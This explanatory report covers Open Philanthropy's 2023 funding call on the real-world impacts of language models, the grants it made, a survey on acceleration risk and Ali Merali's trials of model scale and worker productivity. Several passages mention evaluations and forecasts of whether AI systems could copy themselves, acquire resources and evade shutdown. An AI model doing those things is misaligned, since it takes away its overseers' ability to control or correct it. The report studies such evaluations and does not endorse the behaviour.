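# Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for research on the real-world impacts of language models

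## What the call was and why it was made

On 10 November 2023 Open Philanthropy, an organisation that directs large charitable gifts, invited researchers to study how AI systems such as ChatGPT would affect the world over the next few years. It wanted to know whether these systems made people faster or better at their jobs, who used them and for what, and what informed forecasters expected next. This invitation (the "impacts call") stayed open for just under six months and led to about $2 million in grants. On the same day Open Philanthropy published a companion request (the "benchmark call") for tests of how well AI systems could do consequential work on their own.

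Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was not strictly a foundation, because it recommended grants while Tuna and Moskovitz kept control of their own money, as its chief executive explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). He put its staff at about 110 and its annual giving at more than $750 million, so the impacts call took up less than 0.3% of one year's giving. On 18 November 2025 the organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving, mainly because it had started working with many donors and outsiders still thought of Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

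### Language models and agents in late 2023

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to produce text. The best known in late 2023 was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Researchers mostly measured such models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare systems. MATH, for example, consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

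Benchmark scores had risen much faster than forecasters expected. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest funded by Open Philanthropy in which superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) predicted scores for June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, and the best model reached 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, they expected 57% and the best model got 68%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. These figures come from *Language models surprised us*, an August 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence that Ajeya Cotra, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker behind both calls, drafted with the journalist Kelsey Piper. The MATH forecast is not quite as bad as it looks, since nearly all of the jump came from a single paper that appeared one day before the contest's deadline, but the forecasters had thought even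 20% extremely unlikely. Cotra concluded that people needed to get good at predicting what language models could do "in the real world, not just on benchmarks", and ten weeks after the post she was offering funding for work on this.

The calls were also about agents. An agent is a language model set up to take a series of actions with tools toward a goal. A program carries out each action the model picks, reports the result back to it, and keeps a history of these steps. In the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy gave two examples of how agents differ from chatbots. A chatbot can write the first draft of a simple program, but a capable agent could also test it, search the web for help and fix the bugs. A capable agent could also steal someone's identity, rather than just give advice on how to do it.

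The agents of 2023 were far from that. In the same month as the calls, Mialon and colleagues introduced *GAIA* (2023), a set of questions for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists average scores on it of 91% for people, 14.6% for GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools), and 5% for AutoGPT, a popular program for turning GPT-4 into an agent. GPT-4 alone scored 4%, so AutoGPT added almost nothing. Neither AutoGPT nor GPT-4 with plugins solved any questions at the hardest level. Even the 14.6% overstates the system's ability, because Mialon and colleagues picked the plugins by hand for each question.

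Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes on half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes on software tasks. Open Philanthropy was asking about the near future of agents when they barely worked, and the people it asked had very little evidence. Three years after the calls, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

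### The disagreement behind the call

Open Philanthropy made the impacts call because, according to its *Request for Proposals*, there was "no expert consensus" on what systems built from language models would be able to do within a few years, and the right approach to policy and safety depended on the answer. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, which announced both calls, Cotra (2023) described one camp that expected AI to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, and another that expected it to have a modest impact before running into fundamental limits.

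Open Philanthropy's staff held a webinar for applicants on 29 November 2023. In their slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (RFPs are requests for proposals, and LLMs are large language models), they wrote that some people think scaled-up models and agents will be able to automate most remote jobs within a few years, while others think language models are "a parlor trick".

Open Philanthropy cited prominent researchers on both sides. One side included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the other researchers who wrote a paper with them, who wanted people to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans across many critical domains "within this decade or the next". The other included Yann LeCun, who thought researchers would abandon the current kind of language model within a few years, and Andrew Ng, who in August 2023 put human-level AI 30 to 50 years away.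 Gary Marcus thought there was at least an 80% chance that human-level AI would need something beyond deep learning, the method behind all these models.

These views lead to very different policies. Open Philanthropy argued that if agents soon outperformed people across the board, they could probably cause catastrophic harm, and governments might be right to control them as they control nuclear weapons, up to a worldwide ban on building the most advanced models. If the capabilities were mostly hype, the same measures would be a huge and damaging overreach. If the truth lay somewhere in between, the details would matter most, because governments could aim their rules at the particular things agents did well.

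Britain had already held its AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the United States had issued an executive order on AI. According to the webinar slides, much regulation and much of companies' self-regulation relied on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. For example, under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic planned to test whether a model could gather resources, navigate computer systems and avoid being shut down. The staff thought there were too few capability evaluations and that the existing ones were poor proxies for real-world impact.

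The existing tests were too weak. Most posed self-contained questions, and the few that tested agents mostly used games or small web chores such as cancelling an order. Open Philanthropy pointed out that even if the next generation of agents did every such chore perfectly, nobody would know how close they were to doing a professional's job. In 2025 the organisation asked for proposals again, in *Capability evaluations are not on track*, because it still did not think the methods were mature enough for how heavily governance relied on them.

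The strongest evidence that benchmark scores could not settle the argument over AI's dangers came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters debate the chances of catastrophe. Open Philanthropy reported that the most worried third of participants gave a median chance of 7.5% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected nearly the same test results in 2030, about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU. They disagreed about what systems with such scores would do.

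A follow-up project found that the two groups did disagree about whether an evaluator would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could devise ways to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The worried group's median forecast was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics also indicated that they would become more worried if an evaluator did reach that conclusion before 2030. Such an answer rests on a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens first. In an example from METR (2025), experts and superforecasters were asked to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects. Experts gave a median chance of 20.5%, and superforecasters 18%, that AI progress would then speed up threefold. Conditional forecasts allow people who disagree about whether the first event will happen to agree beforehand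 on what it would mean.

In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra predicted that many experts would soon be surprised again. She also predicted that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025, whereas both groups in the tournament had expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. Although she had a view of her own, her test for a good benchmark was fair to both sides. A high score should make a sceptic more open to the idea of rapid automation, and a low score should make a worried expert less worried for the time being.

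### How the two calls differed

The narrow, detailed benchmark call asked applicants for a set of tasks that an agent performs by acting on an outside environment, along with at least one agent's results on them. Open Philanthropy ranked proposals mainly by three properties. The tasks should resemble work that people do in real professions. The hardest tasks should be consequential, which in practice meant that they would take a human expert at least a few hours. Scores should rise gradually as systems improved, because scores on several benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% with little warning. Applicants could sacrifice low cost, exact reproducibility and a large number of tasks to achieve these properties.

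The benchmark call also explicitly excluded randomized trials and projects to collect expert opinion. Those went to the impacts call, which the staff introduced at the webinar with a slide that read only "RFP 2: Everything else". Seven of the fifteen slides dealt with the benchmark call. The staff said they preferred it because they expected autonomous agents to be influential, most accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe involved such agents, and few existing evaluations covered them.

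The eight kinds of project listed under "everything else" included interviews, forecasting tournaments, randomized trials and surveys. A randomized trial is an experiment that assigns people to different conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcomes to the conditions. In one trial that Open Philanthropy cited, GitHub found that programmers with its AI assistant Copilot took about one hour to write a small web server, while those without it took about two. A survey asks a sample of people the same questions to learn about a larger group. For example, a pollster might ask a thousand randomly chosen workers whether they used ChatGPT last week. Either method can show things that a benchmark misses, such as whether a model that does well on a test slows its users down or goes unused.

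Open Philanthropy said it was especially interested in forecasts of real-world effects conditional on benchmark performance, which linked this call to the benchmark call. Grantees of the benchmark call would build the tests, and forecasters under the impacts call would estimate the real-world effects of models that reached a given score.

Because the call was broad, Open Philanthropy expected proposals to vary more in how well they served its aims than those for its benchmark call. It warned applicants that it was therefore more likely to reject their proposals and might take longer over the ones it funded. It told anyone whose idea suited both calls to consider the benchmark call instead.

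### Terms, authors and closing

Anyone could apply to either call, whether independently or from a university, nonprofit or company, though grants to companies came with restrictions and took longer to arrange. The money could cover computing costs and paid access to models. Open Philanthropy expected grants for the benchmark call to be $0.3 million to $3 million over six months to two years. The text of the impacts call did not include a range, but the webinar slide on how to apply to both calls listed the same range and no deadline.

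Both calls excluded projects to build more capable agents or tools, as well as tests of whether models are misaligned or whether users can trick them into ignoring their safety rules. The staff also ruled out most toy settings, though they acknowledged that simulations can be hard to distinguish from games. Excluding work on better agents fits a worry Open Philanthropy stated, that good measurements might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It judged this risk real but smaller than the benefit.

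Cotra wrote most of the impacts call, with Isabel Juniewicz and Tom Davidson. Javier Prieto contributed ideas and looked into possible grants. They thanked Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, among others, for discussions. The institute later ran an expert panel that was partly funded through the call. Cotra wrote the benchmark call mainly with Max Nadeau and Juniewicz. It included a disclosure that METR, whose tests it cited as good examples, had started inside an organisation founded by Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano, who no longer worked at either.

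On 5 April 2024 Open Philanthropy replaced the full proposal with a form of at most 300 words. In the same notice it announced that it would suspend the impacts call on 3 May "to focus on other priorities", and the call never reopened. The benchmark call ran until 26 July. By its own count, Open Philanthropy gave out $25 million through the benchmark call, more than twelve times the $2 million that went to everything else. That $2 million would have covered only six grants of the smallest size on the webinar slide.

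## Which methods the call listed and where the money went

### Eight kinds of project

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* listed eight kinds of project as examples, beginning with randomized trials of whether people do real work faster or better with a language model. It cited GitHub's programming trial and a September 2023 working paper in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants. On many tasks these consultants were faster and did better work than a control group without it, but on some tasks their work was worse. In a draft she had circulated that summer, Cotra also asked for trials that compared models of different sizes, and for trials in programming and machine-learning research to learn whether AI was speeding up AI development.

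The call next listed polls on whether members of the public used language models, how much, for which tasks, and how useful they found them. Business.com and Fishbowl had run informal polls, but Open Philanthropy had not seen a rigorous one with random sampling. It was also interested in longer interviews with users about where the models did and didn't help, and surveys about a few important uses, such as automating software development or AI research with agents.

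The third suggestion was to interview people involved in deploying agents, including product teams at AI companies, organisations that help other firms adopt AI, venture capitalists, and the firms using it. Open Philanthropy expected these people to know a lot about what agents were good for, how much agents raised productivity, and where they fell short. A poll of the public would capture little of this, especially in 2023, when few people had used an agent.

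Open Philanthropy also wanted someone to collect real-world examples of people using language models. Researchers could scrape them from Reddit, invite people to submit them to a database, or work with a company whose customers agreed to share theirs. Such a collection would not be a representative sample, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged, so researchers could not use it to estimate how common a use is. But thousands of attempts to use a model in a real job might reveal patterns in what the models do well and badly. Plenty of individual stories were online, but Open Philanthropy knew of nobody gathering and analysing them.

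The fifth suggestion was to collect key numbers in one place. Epoch, a research group, already did this for figures such as the cost of large training runs, and HELM, a Stanford project, did it for benchmark scores. Open Philanthropy wanted similar collections for the revenue and users of language-model products, the valuations of companies exposed to them, and spending on research, chips and data centres. It also suggested tracking wider economic indicators such as real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. These might rise if investors expected much faster growth from AI, so tracking them could show what people with money at stake believed. A third collection would cover agents' scores on benchmarks, including those Open Philanthropy was about to fund through its benchmark call.

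Interactive demonstrations let people guess what a language model can do and then find out. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, had built a game in which players predict whether GPT-4 will succeed at tasks, and he was willing to share the code with someone who would extend and maintain it. Sage, a small organisation that makes tools for thinking about the future, had worked with the research group FAR AI on demonstrations that compare models of increasing scale. Such projects mainly teach the public, but they can also give researchers people's guesses and conversations to study.

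The seventh method was expert forecasting, for which Open Philanthropy suggested either a survey, like the one AI Impacts ran in 2022, or a competition, like the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Most of the other methods measure what models already do and leave the reader to extrapolate. Forecasters do this themselves, and if they give numbers, anyone can check their forecasts later.

Open Philanthropy's last suggestion was a synthesis of all the available evidence, including benchmark scores, case studies, market projections and expert surveys, to reach an overall judgement about what language-model systems would soon be able to do. General overviews of AI existed, including market reports by McKinsey, but Open Philanthropy wanted something narrower, more systematic and frequently updated. As an example, it cited an article in *Asterisk Magazine* by the forecaster Jonathan Mann, who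 reached a definite conclusion about how likely these systems were to replace tech jobs.

### The seven grants

Seven grants fit the call. They total $1,836,744, compared with the $2 million that Open Philanthropy announced. The table lists them alongside the call's eight suggestions, in their original order, and gives shares as percentages of the $1,836,744.

| Suggested project | Grant | Amount | Share |
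|---|---|---:|---:|
| Randomized trials | Ali Merali, trials on model scale and human performance | $54,650 | 3.0% |
| Polls | Rethink Priorities, surveys and interviews on use | $115,887 | 6.3% |
| Interviews with deployers | None found | – | – |
| Collected case studies | Carnegie Mellon University, use-case database | $266,805 | 14.5% |
| Collected case studies | UC Santa Barbara, use-case database | $133,402 | 7.3% |
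| Key statistics | None found | – | – |
| Interactive demonstrations | None found | – | – |
| Expert forecasts | Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | $1,071,000 | 58.3% |
| Expert forecasts | Forecasting Research Institute, red-line evaluations | $125,000 | 6.8% |
| Syntheses (loose fit) | Jennifer Lin, report on planning | $70,000 | 3.8% |
| **Total** | | **$1,836,744** | **100%** |

The expert panel received 58% of the money, and the Forecasting Research Institute received 65%, including the red-line project. Randomized trials, the first method on the list, received 3%. When Cotra announced the call, she gave trials, polls and expert forecasts as examples of what she wanted. Together these received about three quarters of the money, and nearly all of that went to forecasts.

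Open Philanthropy could choose only among the proposals it received, and some methods cost much more than others, so these shares are not a ranking of the methods. The panel grant covers two years and comes to about $535,000 a year. The red-line grant is much smaller, at $125,000, but the project was due to last only three months, so its annual rate is nearly the same, at $500,000.

A red-line evaluation tests whether an AI system has reached a capability judged too dangerous to accept without further safeguards. Open Philanthropy paid the institute to turn such red lines into precise tests and to forecast their results. It later gave the institute another $358,850 for similar work on what it called tripwire evaluations. The total excludes that money because Open Philanthropy did not mention the impacts call in connection with it.

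The two university grants paid for one project, a database and taxonomy of how people use language models. Hong Shen and Fei Fang led the Carnegie Mellon part, according to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University — LLM Use Case Database*, and William Wang led the Santa Barbara part. Carnegie Mellon's grant was almost exactly double Santa Barbara's. The two grants totaled $400,207, or 22% of the money, which made collected case studies the second-largest use of it.

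Merali's grant was for a series of trials estimating how much a model's scale affects the performance of people who use it on economically relevant tasks. Cotra had wanted this kind of study since the summer draft. A trial that compares people with and without a model measures only that model's effect. Comparing several models of different scale lets researchers estimate how much a larger one might add, which is closer to what a forecaster needs.

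At Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, David Moss led surveys and interviews on how various groups use and perceive language models at work and in daily life. Open Philanthropy did not say the interviews were with people who deploy agents, so the table counts the whole grant under polls.

Lin's grant is the hardest to match to one of the call's suggestions. Open Philanthropy paid her to write a public report on whether language models can do model-based planning, which means using an internal model of how the world works to compare possible actions before choosing one. Her report covers one ability, whereas the call described a synthesis as an overall judgement about what systems can do. If the report doesn't count as a synthesis, four of the eight suggestions received no grant.

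### How firmly the grants belong to the call

Open Philanthropy said it made five of the seven grants through a request for proposals on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of language models. Those five, to Merali, Rethink Priorities, the two universities and Lin, total only $640,744. Open Philanthropy attributed the red-line grant to a "funding stream" with the same description, which is almost certainly the same request for proposals.

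The evidence linking the largest grant to the call is less direct. Open Philanthropy described the panel as a group of AI experts who would forecast "AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts, and other topics", and did not mention any call. But in the closing notice of 3 May 2024, it wrote that the $2 million included "a forthcoming experts panel forecasting the capabilities and economic impacts of AI". The totals also suggest that the panel was included, since the other six grants come to only $765,744.

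Open Philanthropy described the panel's grant in two ways, so anyone adding up the grants could also count it twice. In the earlier description, Open Philanthropy called the recipient the Forecasting Research *Initiative* and said the experts would forecast potentially harmful capabilities and "developmental benchmarks", without mentioning economic impacts. The amount and two-year term are identical, so both descriptions are of the same grant.

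Rethink Priorities and the red-line project received their awards in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use* and *Forecasting Research Institute — Red-line Evaluations*. Carnegie Mellon received its award in May. Good Ventures' *Ali Merali — Economics Research on AI Model Scaling Effects* dates Merali's award to July, about two months after the call had closed. Open Philanthropy may have agreed to his grant by 3 May and completed it later, or may have added it afterwards. The grant was only $54,650, so its timing matters little.

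That leaves a gap of $163,256 between the seven grants and the announced total. Rounding could explain all of it, but two other grants are worth checking.

The better candidate is a $550,000 grant to Sage, awarded in May 2024 according to Good Ventures' *Sage — AI Explainers*. It paid for public explainers and demonstrations of AI capabilities on the website AI Digest. These closely match the sixth suggestion, for which Open Philanthropy had cited Sage's own work as an example. However, Open Philanthropy did not connect the grant with the call, and no closing notice links the two, as one does for the panel. Adding the grant would bring the total to $2,386,744, which still rounds to $2 million, so the total does not rule it out. Including it would also lower the panel's share to 45% and the trials' share to 2.3%, and make interactive demonstrations the second-largest category, at 23%.

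The other candidate is a grant of $470,731 to the University of California, San Diego, for research led by Benjamin Bergen on how persuasive language models are. The models would try to change people's minds, encourage cooperation or defection in classic games, and negotiate for hidden goals, all in open conversation. Open Philanthropy named neither call when it described the grant. The study also fits the list poorly because it tests the models themselves in game-like settings, and staff had told applicants at the webinar that most toy settings were out of scope. Adding this grant alone would bring the total to $2,307,475. Adding both candidates would bring it to $2,857,475, which rounds to $3 million, so at least one was probably funded outside this call. On this evidence both are best left out, though there is more doubt about Sage.

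### Beside the benchmark call

One grant under the $25 million benchmark call was larger than all seven impacts grants combined. In July 2024, Stanford University received $2,937,000 for a team led by Percy Liang to test how well agents can carry out cyberattacks, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*.

The typical grant was also much smaller under the impacts call. The median of the seven grants was $125,000, and only the panel grant reached $0.3 million, the smallest size on the webinar slide. Some of the difference arises because a benchmark grant may have to cover engineers and a lot of computing, while a survey or written report requires much less. The difference also fits the staff's stated priority on benchmarks.

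### Does measuring AI speed it up?

Both calls faced the objection that better measurements of AI might hasten the dangers they were meant to reveal. Four days after the launch, Cotra posted *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), which described two ways this could happen. A study might demonstrate a commercial use for language models and attract more investment, or researchers might use a new measurement to improve their designs and training methods more quickly. Cotra thought acceleration was harmful, other things being equal, because the world was not ready for very powerful AI. She expected the work she wanted to fund to bring superhuman AI closer, but she thought two benefits outweighed this. Good measurements would convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and would make it possible to require precautions once models reached particular capabilities.

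Before going ahead, Cotra wanted to know whether she was subject to the "unilateralist's curse". When many people could each launch a project on their own, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to launch it. A harmful project can therefore go ahead even when most of the people who considered it would have decided against it. One remedy is to ask the others first and give weight to their answers.

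Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. She tried to cover the main groups and schools of thought, including academics, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. She sent each person a page on the risks and benefits and about four pages on the projects she had in mind, and asked for replies by 8 September 2023. Thirty replied. Those who agreed to be named included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Cotra's husband, Paul Christiano.

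The main question was whether running the call would do more good than harm, ignoring what else the same time and money could have achieved.

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---:|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Twenty-five of the 30 were at least leaning in favour. Their first instincts were more divided, with sixteen feeling positive about the idea and eleven feeling torn or finding it complicated. Twenty-five rated the independence of their own views at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

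This is decent evidence that Cotra was not acting against the judgement of her field. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would still have made up 53% of those she asked. But she chose the sample herself, told people first that she wanted to launch the project, and did not make the survey anonymous. One reader objected that an independent party should have run it, since Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field. People who have or want a grant may be reluctant to tell a grantmaker that her plan is harmful.

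The survey also provides little information about the impacts call in particular. When Cotra wrote to people, she had a single call in mind, which she later split in two. Her description began with tests of agents, which became the benchmark call, and respondents gave one overall opinion of the combined plan. Jonathan Uesato, who was positive overall, wrote that he was more confident about evaluations of dangerous capabilities than about measurements of real-world capabilities in general.

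Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but thought much depended on how much the money would support research on making agents better. He would have opposed a $5 million training run on a large variety of games, but thought runs under $1 million were probably fine. His concern applies mostly to the benchmark call. At least two of its grants, $1,045,620 to Princeton and $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon, went to teams led by professors who also develop agents. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, co-founded a company that makes an open-source software agent. Max Nadeau had said in the webinar that applicants would need to do some work building capable agents to show what existing models could do, but that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

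None of the seven impacts grants paid for building agents. The grant for the database of use cases probably came closest to Cotra's own examples of harm, because a catalogue of what people do with language models could give companies ideas for products. But a $400,000 academic project seems unlikely to add much to what those companies were already learning from their customers.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI, answered "No idea" and mainly doubted the benefits. He thought evaluations might create a false sense of security and might measure the real problems poorly. Even if they measured them well, he saw no workable plan for responding once dangerous capabilities were found. He preferred that people work immediately on hard limits to capabilities and on other approaches to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, then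 a researcher at OpenAI, answered "Positive" but put the chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time at about 50%. Respondents had been told to ignore opportunity cost when answering the main question, so the 25 favourable answers do not settle that point.

Open Philanthropy replied briefly in the text of the benchmark call, accepting that the argument was plausible and referring readers to Cotra's survey for how it had reached its decision. In *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the staff added that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing a benchmark. The presenter's personal view was that, for most benchmarks, agreement about capabilities and better governance were worth the acceleration. Secrecy is less useful for the projects in the impacts call. A company can run a private benchmark on its models and act on the score, but a survey or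 forecast can't change the minds of people who disagree unless it reaches them.

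## Randomized trials of professionals using weaker and stronger models

The call's one grant for randomized trials went to Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University. He ran a trial with translators in 2024 and another with consultants, data analysts and managers in 2025. In both, he gave some people weak models and others strong ones. He thanked Open Philanthropy for funding the first trial and Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, for funding the second. The grant was for a series of trials, so it may have covered both.

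### One model or none

Each trial that Open Philanthropy had given as an example compared a single model with no model. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes GitHub's trial, in which researchers hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and asked each to write a small web server. The researchers randomly chose who could use Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Pay ranged from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, so Copilot cut the time by 55.8%. This estimate is rough because so few people took part, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 21% to 89%. The researchers checked that each server passed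 twelve automatic tests but did not otherwise measure the quality of the code.

The trial with consultants was larger and closer to real work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good prompts. About half developed a new shoe for a niche market through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had tried these tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and knew it did them well. On a ten-point scale, graders gave an average of 4.4 to the consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those who also had the introduction. The consultants with GPT-4 took 25% less time.

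The other half had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had designed the problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful human guidance. Of the consultants without AI, 84% found the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. The consultants with GPT-4 also finished sooner and got higher marks for coherence, so their wrong answers may have been harder to spot.

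Neither trial helps much with the question behind the call, which was what the next models would do. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and the consultants used GPT-4, but the two results don't show how much better GPT-4 was, because the people, tasks and pay all differed. Publication is also slow; the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and the journal article appeared in March 2026.

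### Thirteen models and 300 translators

Merali randomly assigned each worker one of 13 language models or none. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. He then fitted a line to the results to estimate how much people's work changed with each tenfold increase in training compute.

AI researchers already had lines of this kind, called scaling laws, for models on their own. The best known describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink steadily as training compute grows. But nobody knows what a given reduction in those errors is worth in hours or dollars. Merali wanted scaling laws for the time people took, the quality of their work and what they earned.

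For the first trial, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators through Freelancer and Fiverr. Equal numbers translated from English into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, and more than 70% had at least three years of experience. Each translated one text without any software, as a measure of skill, and then five more under randomly assigned conditions, for a total of 1,800 translations. In the plan registered publicly before the trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024), Merali specified a new random draw for each of the five texts, so a translator could work with several different models. Having no model was one of fourteen equally likely conditions, so only about 108 of the 1,500 later translations serve as the comparison group.

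The texts were each a paragraph long and took about ten minutes to translate. They included a summary of an economics paper on drug prices, a political question about a poor harvest, and a passage of fiction. The translators rated them 3.5 out of 5 for similarity to their usual work. Everyone who finished earned $10, plus $2 for each translation that scored at least 6 out of 7, so good work could more than double a translator's pay. Three experienced translators graded every translation and earned bonuses for giving grades close to one another's.

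With any model, the average time per text fell 31%, from 601 seconds to 414, and grades rose from 4.51 to 4.71. The raw difference in grades is not statistically significant, but it grows to 0.24 points and becomes significant after Merali adjusts for language and text.

Stronger models helped more. Each tenfold rise in training compute cut the time by 51 seconds, or 12.3% of the average time with a model. Merali also analysed the logarithm of time, which captures proportional changes directly, and found a saving of about 9%. By either method, the effect is unlikely to be chance. Each tenfold rise also raised grades by a quarter of a point, or 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the grades are spread), and increased earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 16.1%. The models covered only a little more than a hundredfold range of compute, so any prediction for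 much larger models is an extrapolation.

Merali also split the translators into a faster and a slower half by their time on the first text. For each tenfold increase in compute, the slower half saved about 90 seconds per text and the faster half about 21. Merali reports these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%, but both percentages use roughly the same overall average as their base, which exaggerates the proportional difference. His regression results imply that the slower half took about ten minutes per text with a model and the faster half about four. Relative to their own averages, the slower half saved about 15% and the faster half about 9%, though the estimate for the faster half is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

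### Consultants, data analysts and managers

The second trial, Merali's (2025) *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, a website where researchers find participants. Recruits had to report earning more than $40,000 a year, have at least a year of experience in their field, and pass a screening survey that excluded about 90% of applicants. Each was again given one of 13 models or none, but this time the models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5.

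The average task took 26 minutes. Some tasks needed only analysis and writing, such as interpreting the results of a business experiment. Others, which Merali calls agentic, also needed several steps with other tools or documents, such as making a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it. In one of these, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on opening a textile factory in Greece by checking it against two long reports from the International Monetary Fund. People earned $15 for acceptable work, meaning a grade of at least 2 out of 7, and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more. Experienced members of the same professions graded the work.

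Merali reports that access to any model raised base earnings per minute by 81% and total earnings per minute, including bonuses, by 146%. Grades rose by 0.6 points, or 0.34 standard deviations.

The two earnings figures are too high. Merali treats $0.69 a minute as the base earnings of people without a model, but that number is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it is the predicted figure for only one particular profession and task. Overall, people without a model averaged $0.98 a minute and people with one averaged $1.47, a gain of 50%. With bonuses, the averages were $1.34 and $2.30, a gain of 71%.

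The 50% rise in earnings per minute is a poor measure of how much time the models saved. Among the same people, the average time per task fell by 6%, from 1,600 seconds to 1,499, or by 9% after adjusting for profession and task. Neither fall is distinguishable from chance. Earnings per minute can rise much more than this because quick finishers weigh heavily in the average. Someone who hands in acceptable work after 5 minutes has earned $3 a minute, while someone who takes 25 minutes has earned 60 cents a minute. If a model lets a minority finish very quickly, average earnings per minute jump even though total hours barely change. On this evidence, an employer who gave everyone a chatbot could expect better work, but not a large saving in hours.

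### The 8% a year and where it came from

Merali's main result is that people took about 8% less time, or two minutes on a 25-minute task, for each year of model progress. He measured progress by counting the months from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to each model's release.

He then estimated the effect of training compute alone. The paper says that a tenfold rise in compute cut the time by 6.3%, while Merali's post about the trial says 5.9%. Both numbers come from the same coefficient, −0.0608 on the natural logarithm of time. The correct saving is 5.9%, because a tenfold rise in compute multiplies the time by e^−0.0608, or 0.941. The 6.3% is how much longer people would take if compute fell to a tenth, since e^0.0608 is 1.063.

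From these estimates Merali worked out how much of the yearly gain came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms, by which he means improvements in model design, software and training:

- The coefficient for release date is 0.0069 a month, which makes 0.083 a year, or about 8.3%.
- Training compute grew about 6.2-fold a year among the models in the trial. The base-10 logarithm of 6.2 is 0.79, so a year's growth is worth 0.79 of a tenfold rise. Multiplying 0.79 by 0.0608 gives 0.048.
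- Subtracting 0.048 from 0.083 leaves 0.035, which he attributes to algorithms.

By this arithmetic, compute accounts for 58% of the gain and algorithms for 42%, the same shares Merali gives in his closing discussion. His abstract gives 56% and 44%, which is the split you get by using 0.0071, the monthly coefficient from a simpler version of his regression.

The data are too weak to support either split. The 95% confidence interval for the compute coefficient runs from about −0.18 to +0.06, so compute could account for all of the yearly gain or for none of it. Among consultants alone, more compute was associated with slightly longer times, the opposite of the overall estimate.

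Part of the 8% may also come from the difference between having a model and having none, rather than from newer models being better. In the regression on release date, Merali included the people who had no model, about a third of the sample, and treated them as if they had a model from month zero. He left them out when he estimated the effect of compute, so when he subtracts one estimate from the other, he counts any effect of simply having a model in the share for algorithms.

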